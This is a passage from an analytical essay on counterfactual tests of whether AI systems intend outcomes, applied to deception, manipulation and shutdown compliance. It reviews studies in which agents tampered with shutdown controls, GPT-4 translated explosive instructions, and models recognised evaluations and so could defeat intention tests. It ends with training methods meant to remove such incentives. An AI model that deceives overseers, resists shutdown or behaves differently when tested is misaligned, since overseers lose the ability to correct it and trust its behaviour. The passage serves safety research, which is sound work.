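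The exception can change whether an AI counts as deceptive. Suppose the second system always works, but the AI loses 4 when it vouches, and there is no bonus. Always helping averages 10, and helping only when aligned, the honest policy, averages 9. Guaranteeing that the AI stays on when unaligned leaves the honest policy at 9, and guaranteeing that the second system stays silent in that case lowers it to 1. With both guarantees, the honest policy averages 11, which is more than always helping, so the AI intends to stay on and deceives the human. An AI that helps to avoid this loss therefore counts as deceptive, while one that helps to earn a bonus does not, even though both were certain to stay on.

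### Freezing the backup

A modeller could adapt Halpern and Pearl's method by holding the backup's behaviour fixed at what it actually was throughout the test. In the shutdown game with the bonus, the second system stayed silent, so it would also stay silent under the honest policy. The averages would then match those without the second system, and an unaligned AI would again intend both to stay on and to get the bonus.

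This change restores all three verdicts, because each depends on whether the AI intends the human's decision. It also removes the odd result for unreliable backups. If the second system stays silent in every setting, an unaligned AI intends to stay on whether or not its backup would have worked.

The repair fails if the second system vouches for every AI, including those that help. With its behaviour frozen, it still vouches for the AI and so keeps the AI on. Halpern discusses a similar case in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest. On his modified definition, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and each is part of it.

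Halpern shows that a more detailed model can change this result. If the model has variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each count as a cause. A modeller could similarly record whether the human ran the AI because of its help alone, the vouching alone or both. With the first two variables frozen at their actual value of "no", the AI would be shut down if it didn't help. It would then count as intending to stay on, but only because the modeller had chosen to record the human's reasons.

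Freezing can also produce situations that the model rules out. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) makes this objection to the standard treatment of Suzy and Billy. In that model, Billy never misses an intact bottle, but the analysis relies on a case where Suzy doesn't throw, so the bottle is intact, and Billy throws and misses. Similarly, freezing the second system means supposing that it stays silent when it would certainly have vouched for the AI.

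Guarantees can also be impossible in practice, so impossibility alone is not a decisive objection. But a guarantee gives the reference policy something the agent gets anyway under its actual policy, while freezing the backup removes something the agent was relying on and so may give it a new reason.

### What the repair wrongly adds

Halpern gives an example in which freezing makes the wrong event a cause. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we freeze the poisoning, the victim survives only with the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it.

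The repaired test could make a similar mistake about intention. Suppose the bodyguard knows about the assassin's plan and gains 10 if the victim survives and 3 for looking diligent. Using the antidote is worth 13 and leaving it out is worth 10, so his only reason to use it is to look diligent. With the poison frozen in place, leaving the antidote out would be worth 0, or 10 with survival guaranteed, 3 with his reputation guaranteed, and 13 with both. The repaired test therefore implies that he used the antidote partly to save the victim, even though the victim was in danger only because he used it.

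A modeller could avoid this by freezing only backups that did nothing, which excludes the assassin. But this restriction still allows mistakes. Suppose an AI gains 10 for staying on and 3 for writing in plain text, which its user prefers. If it used tables instead, a formatting error would look like a serious fault. The operator would shut the AI down on seeing the error, but another program would correct it first.

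Writing in plain text is worth 13 to the AI, and using tables is worth 10. If the AI were guaranteed the 3 for pleasing the user, using tables would also be worth 13, so the AI writes in plain text to please the user. If the correcting program is frozen in its actual, idle state, using tables is worth 0, and it reaches 13 only if the AI is also guaranteed the 10 for avoiding shutdown. By the repaired test, then, the AI writes in plain text partly to avoid shutdown, so a harmless choice of format makes it fail the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance.

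The mistake could also affect the other definitions. The AI would count as manipulating the operator if its influence was covert, and as deceiving them if they happened to have a relevant false belief that the AI did not share.

Halpern suggests using judgements about what is normal to exclude some counterintuitive causes. It would be abnormal for the correcting program to ignore an error, so there is a reason not to freeze it. But it would be just as abnormal for the second system not to vouch for an AI that didn't help. A rule against abnormal situations would therefore prevent the mistake about the correcting program, but it would also rule out the repair that depends on freezing the second system.

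The AI that chooses plain text and the AI that always helps have the same kind of reason for acting, since each earns a bonus and relies on a backup to stay on. The repair counts both as trying to avoid shutdown, while the original test counts neither. The original test seems better when backups are certain to work, since it at least identifies the reason for the agent's choice. When backups are unreliable, judging the whole policy avoids the odd differences between settings without adding these false positives.

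### Groups

A group can overdetermine an outcome without any backup. Suppose a machine has a fault, and an operator keeps it running if at least two of three AIs report that it is safe. Each AI gains 10 if the machine runs and 1 for reporting that it is safe. All three know about the fault but report that the machine is safe, so each gains 11.

If one AI told the truth, the machine would keep running and that AI would earn 10. If it told the truth but were still guaranteed the payment for a favourable report, it would earn 11, so the payment is the only thing it intends. None of the AIs intends the operator's decision, so under the 2023 definition none of them deceives the operator.

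If only two AIs lied, either could stop the machine by telling the truth. Honesty would earn that AI 0. It would earn 10 if the machine were guaranteed to run, 1 if the AI were guaranteed the payment, and 11 if both were guaranteed. Each liar would then intend to keep the machine running. So when a third AI joins the lie, the other two no longer count as deceiving the operator.

Freezing the other two AIs' actions does not make one AI's lie a cause by itself, because those two AIs actually lied and their lies are enough to keep the machine running. In Halpern's terms, any two of the lies together are a cause of the operator's decision, and each lie is only part of a cause.

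One could instead treat the three AIs as a single agent. Lying earns them 33 in total, and telling the truth earns them 0. Telling the truth would earn them 30 if the machine were guaranteed to run, 3 if the payments were guaranteed, and 33 if both were. The group therefore intends to keep the machine running, although no individual AI intends to.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, take a similar approach to blame. In one of their examples, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and they all do. Individually, each fisherman has almost no blame, because he could hardly have changed the outcome.

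Their measure of group blame depends on how much the fishermen could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and how hard coordinating would have been. The group has little blame if no two fishermen speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It gives each member a weighted average of the blame they add to each possible subgroup. It is the only method that divides up exactly the group's total, does not depend on the members' names, and never lowers a member's share when the blame they add to every subgroup rises. In the example of the three lying AIs, no single AI could have stopped the machine, but any two could have. If coordinating takes no effort, the group's blame is 1 and each member's share is a third.

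Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an older measure that gives each member a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other members who would have to change before that member's choice became decisive. In an 11–0 vote, each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each of the three lying AIs would have a responsibility of 1/2, since one other AI would have to tell the truth first. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers how to share responsibility when the results of agents' strategies are uncertain.

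Blame and responsibility come in degrees, but under the definitions of deception and manipulation, an agent either intends an outcome or does not. It is therefore unclear how to divide an intention among several agents. If a group of AIs intended to mislead an operator, a modeller would still have to decide whether each member had deceived the operator or only the group had.

The answer may depend on how the AIs came to act together. If the three are copies of one model, changing the model's policy changes all three reports, so it makes sense to compare the policy under which all three lie with one under which all three tell the truth. If different developers trained them separately and they cannot communicate, nobody chose their joint policy, and treating them as one agent would attribute an intention to a group that could not have formed one.

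## How the verdict depends on the model, the comparison and the agent's rationality

Before applying the counterfactual test, a modeller makes several choices, including which variables and reference policy to use and whether to treat three lying AIs as one agent. If the only evidence is what a system does, the modeller must also assume that it responds rationally to its situation. Any of these choices, or the assumption of rationality, can change the result.

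### One variable or two

The earlier model of Bob's fire had no variable for the garage. If we add one, the fire burns the garage, and the insurer pays because the garage has burned. Bob still gains 7 by setting the fire and 0 by doing nothing. If the garage were going to burn anyway, he would also gain 7 by doing nothing, so he intends to burn it as a means to the payment. As before, he does not intend to destroy Alice's car.

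Now suppose the modeller uses a single variable for the damage, with two values: either nothing burns, or the garage and the car burn. If both were going to burn anyway, doing nothing would gain Bob 7. He therefore intends the garage and the car to burn. The minimality condition cannot exclude the car because it can remove only whole variables or settings, not part of a variable's value. Even if Bob likes Alice and loses 1 when her car burns, he intends the car to burn, since setting the fire and doing nothing would both be worth 6 if the damage were going to happen anyway.

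One sensible rule is to use separate variables for things that can happen separately. Alice might have parked somewhere else, so her car should have its own variable. But the rule is harder to apply when the harm is very close to the means.

### The bomber who needs people only to seem dead

Philosophers call this the closeness problem, which *The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes as the difficulty of telling apart closely related parts of an action. The best-known example comes from Jonathan Bennett. A terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy, and most people would say he intends their deaths. Bennett objects that the bomber only needs them to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked.

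*Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* answers Bennett's case by arguing that something has to create the appearance of death, and that the bomber chose killing over alternatives such as holograms. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the same answer but warns that it does not work for more sophisticated cases.

This dispute is partly about whether the causal graph has an arrow from the deaths to the appearance of death. Suppose ending the war is worth 10 to the bomber and the raid itself is worth −3 to him. If the enemy is demoralised by seeing the bodies, the deaths cause the appearance. If the civilians were going to die anyway, staying at home would then be worth 10 and the raid only 7. He would stay at home, so he intends their deaths.

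But suppose the enemy sees only a ruined district and assumes that everyone in it has died. The bomb causes the ruins and the deaths separately. If the civilians were going to die anyway but the district stayed intact, staying at home would be worth 0. So the bomber does not intend the deaths, although he kills just as many people.

In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci argues that the standard thought experiment leaves too much unspecified, including the bomber's psychology and the world he acts in. Anyone building a causal model of the case must fill in these details without guidance from the original story.

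The loop version of the trolley problem has the same difficulty. The bystander intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but he intends the death too if one variable covers both.

Splitting variables as finely as possible would therefore tend to excuse agents. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) discusses the worry that a "sophisticated" terror bomber could treat civilian deaths as a side effect of making people look dead. Merging everything that usually happens together would lead to the opposite mistake, as with Alice's car.

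### The deceiver who needs only the action

A deceiver may need someone to act but not care what that person believes. In the shutdown game, if the human's belief that the AI is aligned determines whether they run it, an unaligned AI that always helps intends them to hold that belief.

Suppose instead that the human follows a checklist to run any AI that helps, whatever they think of it. The human still forms the false belief, but it doesn't affect the decision. Always helping earns 10, and the table shows what the honest policy of helping only when aligned would earn if the human were certain to believe that an unaligned AI is aligned.

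| Model of the human | Honest policy, with the false belief guaranteed | AI intends the false belief | AI intends the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief determines the decision | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| A checklist determines the decision | 1 | No | Yes |
| A checklist determines the decision, but one variable covers belief and decision | 11 | Yes | Yes |

Under Apollo Research's definition, which requires an attempt to cause a false belief, the AI deceives the human in the first and last rows but not in the middle one. The last two rows describe the same human and AI and differ only in the modeller's choice of variables.

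The 2023 definition of deception gives a different result for the checklist. It defines belief by behaviour, so a human who follows the checklist regardless has no belief about whether the AI is aligned, and the AI therefore does not deceive them. The AI fails the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance in every row because it always intends the human's decision.

An experimenter could test whether the belief matters by telling the human the truth about the AI and seeing whether the human still runs it, but no experiment can show whether the belief and the decision should share a variable.

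### Choosing the reference policy

In the recommender example, suppose half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. If we ignore users who fall asleep, the system earns 1 on average by showing addictive content, which everyone watches. Whether the system intends to keep a given user watching depends on what we compare addictive content with.

| Reference policy | Average | Guarantee needed to reach 1 | Users it intends to watch |
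|---|---|---|---|
| Show what the user prefers | 1 | None | None |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | Users who prefer drama watch | Those who prefer drama |
| Always show drama | 0.5 | Users who prefer comedy watch | Those who prefer comedy |
| Show what the user does not prefer | 0 | Everyone watches | Everyone |

As before, the system intends nothing when its policy is compared with the helpful policy of showing users what they prefer, because the helpful policy does as well without any outcome being guaranteed.

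The formal definition allows a set of reference policies and requires only one of them to pass the test. It leaves unclear whether the minimality condition applies to each policy separately or to the whole set at once. If it applies to each separately, adding policies can only add intentions, and with all four policies the system intends everyone to watch. If it applies to the whole set, including the helpful policy removes every intention. Ward and colleagues say that the system does intend users to watch. If the helpful policy is in the set, that claim holds only when the condition applies to each policy separately.

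The same choice affects all three definitions in the shutdown game. The next table is about an unaligned AI that always helps, with the AI's payoff treated as one variable.

| Reference policy | Average | AI intends to stay on | Deception (2023 definition) | Manipulation, as intentional and covert influence | Shutdown compliance, broad reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help only when aligned | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if covert | Fails |
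| Never help | −10 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if covert | Fails |
| Help only when unaligned | −1 | No | No | No | Passes |

In the last row, an unaligned AI helps and stays on under either policy, so guaranteeing that it stays on would make no difference.

Using never helping as the comparison also changes the result for an aligned AI. If the human were certain to run both types, never helping would average 10, the same as always helping. If the human were certain to run only one type, never helping would average 0. Never helping therefore matches always helping only if both types are guaranteed to run, so an aligned AI also intends to stay on. It does not deceive the human, because the human's belief about it is true, but it does manipulate them if its influence is covert.

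An auditor checking whether an AI is deceptive has good reason to compare it with an honest policy, as Sahbane and colleagues do. For shutdown compliance, it seems more natural to ask what the AI would do if it did not care about staying on. These comparisons agree in the original game, because an AI that cared only about its conduct would help only when aligned.

The two comparisons give different verdicts if the AI also gets the bonus of 3 for helping. An unaligned AI that did not care about staying on would gain 2 by helping and 1 by not helping, so it would always help. This comparison policy is the same as the actual policy, so the AI does not count as intending to stay on. Compared with the honest policy, it counts as intending both to stay on and to get the bonus. Two auditors using the same test could therefore disagree about the AI's intentions because one was checking for deception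 and the other for shutdown compliance. To avoid this, they would have to agree on a reference policy as well as a definition of intention.

### Whose model

The verdict can depend on whether the model represents the agent's beliefs or the world as it is. For example, Louis accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The test normally uses what Ward and colleagues call the agent's subjective model, in which the uncle and the pedestrian are different people. In an objective model, they are the same person and share one variable.

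Suppose Louis gains 10 if his uncle dies and loses 5 if he kills a stranger. In his subjective model, the pedestrian is a stranger, so hitting him is worth −5 and braking is worth 0. Braking is better even without a guarantee that the pedestrian dies, so Louis does not intend the death. In the objective model, the pedestrian is his uncle, so hitting him is worth 10, and braking would be worth as much only if the uncle were going to die anyway. This model therefore wrongly implies that Louis intends to kill his uncle by running him over.

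An AI can also be wrong about its situation. In the version of the shutdown game with a bonus, suppose the AI thinks the human decides by tossing a coin, but the human actually runs any AI that helps. Given what the AI believes, always helping averages 3 and the honest policy averages 2.5. If an unaligned AI were going to get the bonus anyway, the honest policy would average 4, so the AI helps in order to get the bonus. In the objective model, it also helps in order to stay on. An auditor who used that model would conclude that the AI deceives the human and fails to comply with shutdown, even though the AI doesn't know that helping keeps it on.

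The subjective model is therefore the natural one to use, but some agents may not have one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* suggests that we could say an agent that learns by trial and error, without planning, believes its act will cause a result if past experience of that result shaped its policy. The paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

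*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies the counterfactual test to an algorithm's design, treating an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This could cover an indifferent AI whose developers built it to mislead people. But the test considers the developers' reasons rather than the AI's, so it would miss an AI that learned to deceive against their wishes.

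### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues developed their behavioural version of the test because a real AI system's subjective model is difficult to examine. They describe a system by the policy it would follow under each possible intervention on its environment. The guarantee that makes the system change its policy may cover several outcomes, as long as no guarantee covering only some of them would be enough. An observer doesn't need to choose a reference policy, because the policy the system switches to serves as the reference.

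Their Theorem 14 gives two conditions under which this test agrees with the subjective one:

- The system is robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention.
- It follows a policy π instead of an alternative π̂ only if π earns strictly more.

Suppose a robustly optimal system follows π but switches to π̂ once some outcomes are guaranteed. Guaranteeing them does not change π's utility, because π produces them anyway. The system would not switch if π still had higher utility than π̂, so π̂'s utility must be at least as high as π's once the outcomes are guaranteed. This is the inequality in the subjective test.

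Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π̂ earns more than π once the outcomes are certain, an optimal system must give up π. If they earn the same, it could keep following π without losing anything, but the second condition rules this out.

That condition is stronger than it looks. The recommender system shows addictive content even though helpful content would give it the same reward, so it violates the condition if the helpful policy is an available alternative. If users were guaranteed to watch whatever it showed, every policy would get a reward of 1, and the system might keep showing addictive content. The behavioural test would then detect no intention. An experimenter could break the tie by slightly reducing the reward for addictive content, but the system would then switch to helpful content even without the guarantee that users would watch.

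The behavioural test also assumes that the observer and the system share a model. The AI that believes in the coin toss would not react to a promise that the human will run it if it still thought its help had no effect on the decision. The test would then correctly find no intention to stay on. But a system that misunderstood the promise could also fail to react, even if it strongly wanted to stay on.

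### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In the default version, the coin is always at the end of the level, on the far right. Agents trained on that version learned to go to the end, and ignored the coin when researchers placed it directly in front of them. Agents trained with coins in many places collected the coin wherever it was, and stopped heading for the end when they could get the coin immediately.

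On the behavioural test, only the agents trained on varied levels intended to get the coin. The result for the others is inconclusive, because a full test would check every combination of outcomes that might have been their reason for going to the end. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible, and conclude only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, by changing its prompts. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help.

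In another demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", so it seemed to intend the means as well as the end.

The last demonstration had a less convincing result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make the explosive.

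Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. In that case, it would not have intended to teach the user anything. Alternatively, it may have understood the instructions from the start, but the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. On this explanation, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

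All these demonstrations used an old model and only a few example prompts. The translation case also has a more general problem. A sentence in a prompt can do more than guarantee an outcome. Saying that an ambulance is coming also implies that someone has sought help, which may make medical advice seem safer to give. Similarly, telling an AI that its operator will never shut it down might also change its beliefs about the operator or its task.

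### Larger tests

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the behavioural test into multiple-choice benchmarks. One has 669 questions about being helpful or harmless. For example, a user struggling to save money asks for advice, and the model might suggest making a budget. The user then says they already have one. The model counts as having intended the helpful outcome if it switches to another helpful suggestion or a neutral one.

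GPT-4 and the largest models from several other families had nearly perfect scores, and the smallest models had the lowest. But a small model might repeat its advice because it failed to take in the new information, and the paper links low scores to weak reasoning. Showing the larger untuned models a few examples raised their scores considerably, which also suggests that the benchmark partly measures ability.

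A second benchmark has 915 scenarios in which an unethical step becomes useful. In one, a user wants a better job, and the only suitable one is their boss's. The model can suggest that the user discuss their ambitions or spread rumours about the boss. It counts as intending the unethical step if it chooses that step only when the user can't get the job otherwise. No model did this consistently. GPT-4 wrote the questions for both benchmarks, and Ward, Yang and colleagues accept that this makes GPT-4's results partly circular.

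Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on more realistic computer tasks. In one, an agent must finish some analyses before a virtual machine shuts down. It can ask for an extension or take a shortcut by tampering with the shutdown controls. There were seven tasks with eight versions each, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts. The agents took such a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases.

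Two versions permit the shortcut, but in one of them it does not help with the task. Comparing them is close to the counterfactual test, because it checks whether agents still take the shortcut when it gains them nothing. Another version forbids the shortcut and blocks the official route, so an agent cannot finish the task without breaking the rule. This raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points compared with the basic version. The increase suggests that agents often took the shortcut to finish the task, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label for this behaviour does not imply any particular cause.

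Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, in small grid mazes. The model collected a key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal, but in only 17% of runs when there was no door. Removing the door guarantees the way through that the key was for, so by the behavioural test the model usually took the key in order to open the door. When it took the key with no door present, it may have been following an association between keys and progress that it learned from games.

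In another maze, two routes were equally short, and one passed a useless key. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. The second condition of Theorem 14 rules out a preference between equally good routes, and here the preference seems to depend on something irrelevant to the task.

Some measures of intention don't use a guarantee. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives language models a "deceptive intention score", which should be zero for a model that is honest or guesses at random. Most models had non-zero scores, with some consistently biased towards concealing facts and others towards inventing them. This shows that their errors are not random, but a consistent error could be a habit rather than an intention. The counterfactual test would require changing what the error achieves and checking whether the model still makes it.

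*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes generating many scenarios similar to the original instead of relying on one altered case. The method measures the evidence for intentional behaviour in each scenario and adds more scenarios if the combined evidence is inconclusive. This would help with accidental features of a prompt, such as its wording, but not if every scenario relied on the same mistaken model.

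### How rational the agents are

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given. This bears directly on whether they are robustly optimal. Their score is:

- Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

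Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives towers that average 15 cm, and the model could average 18 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure blocks. Its actual towers average 16.5 cm, halfway between the two, so it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

In tests of eight models in spring 2025, most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Motivational prompts helped only partly.

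A system like this might keep its policy when an outcome is guaranteed because it does not work out that another policy has become better. The behavioural test would then miss an intention. More recent models may do better, but the experiments with the useless key suggest that a model can still take steps that gain it nothing.

The maze experiments also show how an observer might take a system's beliefs into account. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. Many of its apparent failures could therefore be rational responses to mistaken beliefs about the maze.

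The reconstruction is only an approximate guide to the model's beliefs. Overall, the model's moves matched the best moves in the real maze more often than those in the reconstructed one. Changing the activity at a single layer also had no effect on the model's choices, so it is unclear whether it uses the information the program reads.

### When the system doubts the guarantee

The behavioural test works only if the system believes the guarantee. Suppose an experimenter tells the AI in the original shutdown game that the human will let it run if it is unaligned, whatever it does. The AI gives probability p to this being true. Always helping is worth 10 to it either way. The honest policy is worth 11 if the promise is genuine and 1 if it is not, so:

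- Expected utility of the honest policy = 11p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 10p

This is more than 10 only if p is above 0.9. An AI that is 80% sure of the promise will keep helping, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that staying on is not its reason for helping. The same mistake would lead the experimenter to clear the AI of deception and manipulation, and the AI would pass the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance.

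Evidence suggests that models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, across 13 benchmarks. They scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier study it cites found scores of up to 0.95 on tasks where models act as agents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined also distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones, with scores above 0.7. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), other researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose.

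None of these results shows that models would notice or disbelieve a guarantee in particular. *EvalDetectBench* also measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. But if an AI did recognise a test, it might behave well in both the original and altered versions, and a test that relies on a change in behaviour would then detect no intention.

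An experimenter could check separately whether a model thinks a guarantee is genuine. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether someone has inserted text into their earlier replies, and a similar question could be used here. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues try to reduce the problem by building guarantees and obstacles into files, tools and working procedures, where an agent can check them for itself, instead of stating them in the prompt.

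## Removing the intention: guarantees that cover all three concepts, and their limits

An experimenter who tests a trained system for an intention can get the wrong answer, for instance because the system doubts the guarantee. A developer may avoid this problem by training the system on an objective that gives it no reason to form the intention. The main practical benefit of using one test for deception, manipulation and shutdown compliance is that a single change to the objective can deal with all three.

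### Paths from a decision to its payoff

Ward and colleagues prove (Theorem 10) that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the variable for that outcome, and from there to the agent's utility. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the variable has the same value under a reference policy. If no path leads from the variable to the agent's utility, fixing the variable cannot improve a reference policy. Fixing the variable is superfluous in both cases, so the minimality condition excludes it.

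In the shutdown game, arrows lead from the AI's decision D to the human's decision T and on to the AI's utility, so the AI can intend to stay on.

The same path is the condition for an instrumental control incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this incentive by supposing that the agent acts optimally, but that one variable takes the value a different action would have given it. The agent has the incentive on that variable if this change affects the agent's expected utility under every optimal policy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes human override as a human decision on which an AI has a control incentive.

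An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without intending to influence it. Suppose staying on matters much less to the AI in the shutdown game, so that its utility is V·D + 0.1·T. An unaligned AI then does best by not helping, which earns it 0.9 because the human shuts it down. It would earn 1.1 if it could refuse to help and have the human respond as if it had helped, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the human's decision, T. But the honest policy of helping only when aligned earns 1 on average, the best alternative earns 0.1, and no guarantee about T would make an alternative match the honest policy. The AI therefore does not intend to influence the human's decision.

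Theorem 11 is a limited converse. For any graph with such a path, one can choose functions and probabilities so that the agent intends the outcome under some policy and in some setting. An agent with such a path need not have the intention, as the AI with little interest in staying on shows. An auditor who has only the graph cannot tell that AI from the original one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results do not show how strong an incentive is, but applying them requires no numbers.

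If no path leads from an AI's decision through the human's decision to the AI's utility, the AI cannot intend anything about what the human decides. It therefore cannot deceive the human under the 2023 definition, and it cannot manipulate their decision if manipulation must be intentional. It also satisfies the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance. This argument doesn't depend on the choice of reference policy. It also shows that the AI cannot intend the human to have a false belief, as long as that belief can affect the AI's utility only through the human's decision.

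### Training as though the outcome were fixed

In practice, what people decide usually does affect how well an AI does, so the path exists. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the world as it is and change how training scores the agent's actions. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want from it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method has four steps:

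1. The developer draws a causal graph and marks the delicate variables.
2. The developer chooses a default action and works out what values the delicate variables would take if the agent took it.
3. Training scores each possible action by the reward it would earn if the delicate variables had those default values.
4. The agent learns the policy with the best score and then acts in the real world, where nothing fixes the delicate variables.

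The default values do not depend on the action that training scores, so the training objective has no path from the action through the delicate variables to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an optimal agent for this objective has no instrumental control incentive on those variables. By Theorem 10, it does not intend to influence them either. The method trains the agent to act as it would in the counterfactual test, where the outcome is guaranteed.

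In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short one earns 10, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. If training treats the person as still standing there even after a push, the short route earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, so it still responds to where the person is but doesn't act to move them.

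In the shutdown game, the delicate variable is the human's decision. If the AI's default action is to help, the human's default decision is to run it, so training scores each action as V·D + 10. If the default action is not to help, the score is V·D − 10. The honest policy is best in both cases. When the human later responds to the AI's actual behaviour, the AI's average falls from 10 to 1 and the human's rises from 0 to 1.

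Some earlier proposals work similarly. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The system then gets no reward for changing those opinions, but is still rewarded for recommending what the user likes.

The method is harder to apply outside simple examples. The developer has to know the causal graph and decide which variables are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this choice a complicated ethical decision. If an action has effects over several steps, the developer cannot tell from experiments alone how much of its reward comes through the permitted paths, so a simulation or further assumptions are needed. As rough substitutes, Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating how a delicate variable usually develops or freezing it at its current value.

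The guarantee also applies only to an agent that is optimal for the new objective. Some of the CoinRun agents learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. An agent trained on a path-specific objective might similarly learn a different goal, which could depend on the human's decision.

The intentions a developer removes depend on which paths they cut. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to analyse a training method that counts an action's immediate reward and an approval score but not later rewards. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the trained agent has no control incentive on later states. But it still has one on the approval score, so the method does not rule out an intention to mislead whoever gives the approval.

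### Two signalling games

Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives against an alternative called shielding in two games. In one of them, the war game, the signaller earns slightly more by always defending than by following the honest policy of defending only when strong.

The table shows what each policy earns in that game and what it would earn if the other side ignored the signal.

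| Other side's behaviour | Always defend | Honest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only if the signaller retreats | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Never attacks | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Always attacks | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Sahbane and colleagues apply a path-specific objective by removing the arrow from the signaller's action to the other side's decision during training. The honest policy is then better by 0.1 whatever the other side does, so the signaller learns it.

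In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a number to another player, who has to guess what the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains if the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more if the other player guessed the next number up, with 0 following 2. Suppose a right guess is worth 1 to the signaller, and guessing the next number is worth 2 in those special cases. Always reporting the true number earns the signaller 1 on average, and misreporting in the special cases earns 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The other player still does best by trusting the signal, since it is right 90% of the time.

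Here the signaller can affect its reward only through the other player's guess. With that path removed, every policy earns the same reward and the signaller learns nothing, so the other player can only guess at random. The method prevents both lies and the honest reports that would benefit both players. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the extreme case, where deleting every utility variable from an agent's planning model is certain to make the agent indifferent, but also stops its reward function from influencing what it does.

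Shielding leaves the paths in place and screens the policies instead:

1. The developer supplies a policy known to be safe, which serves as the first reference policy.
2. During training, the program finds a policy that would earn more.
3. It compares the new policy with the reference policy and checks the three conditions for deception in every setting.
4. If the new policy is not deceptive in any setting, it becomes the new reference policy. Otherwise, the program keeps the old one.

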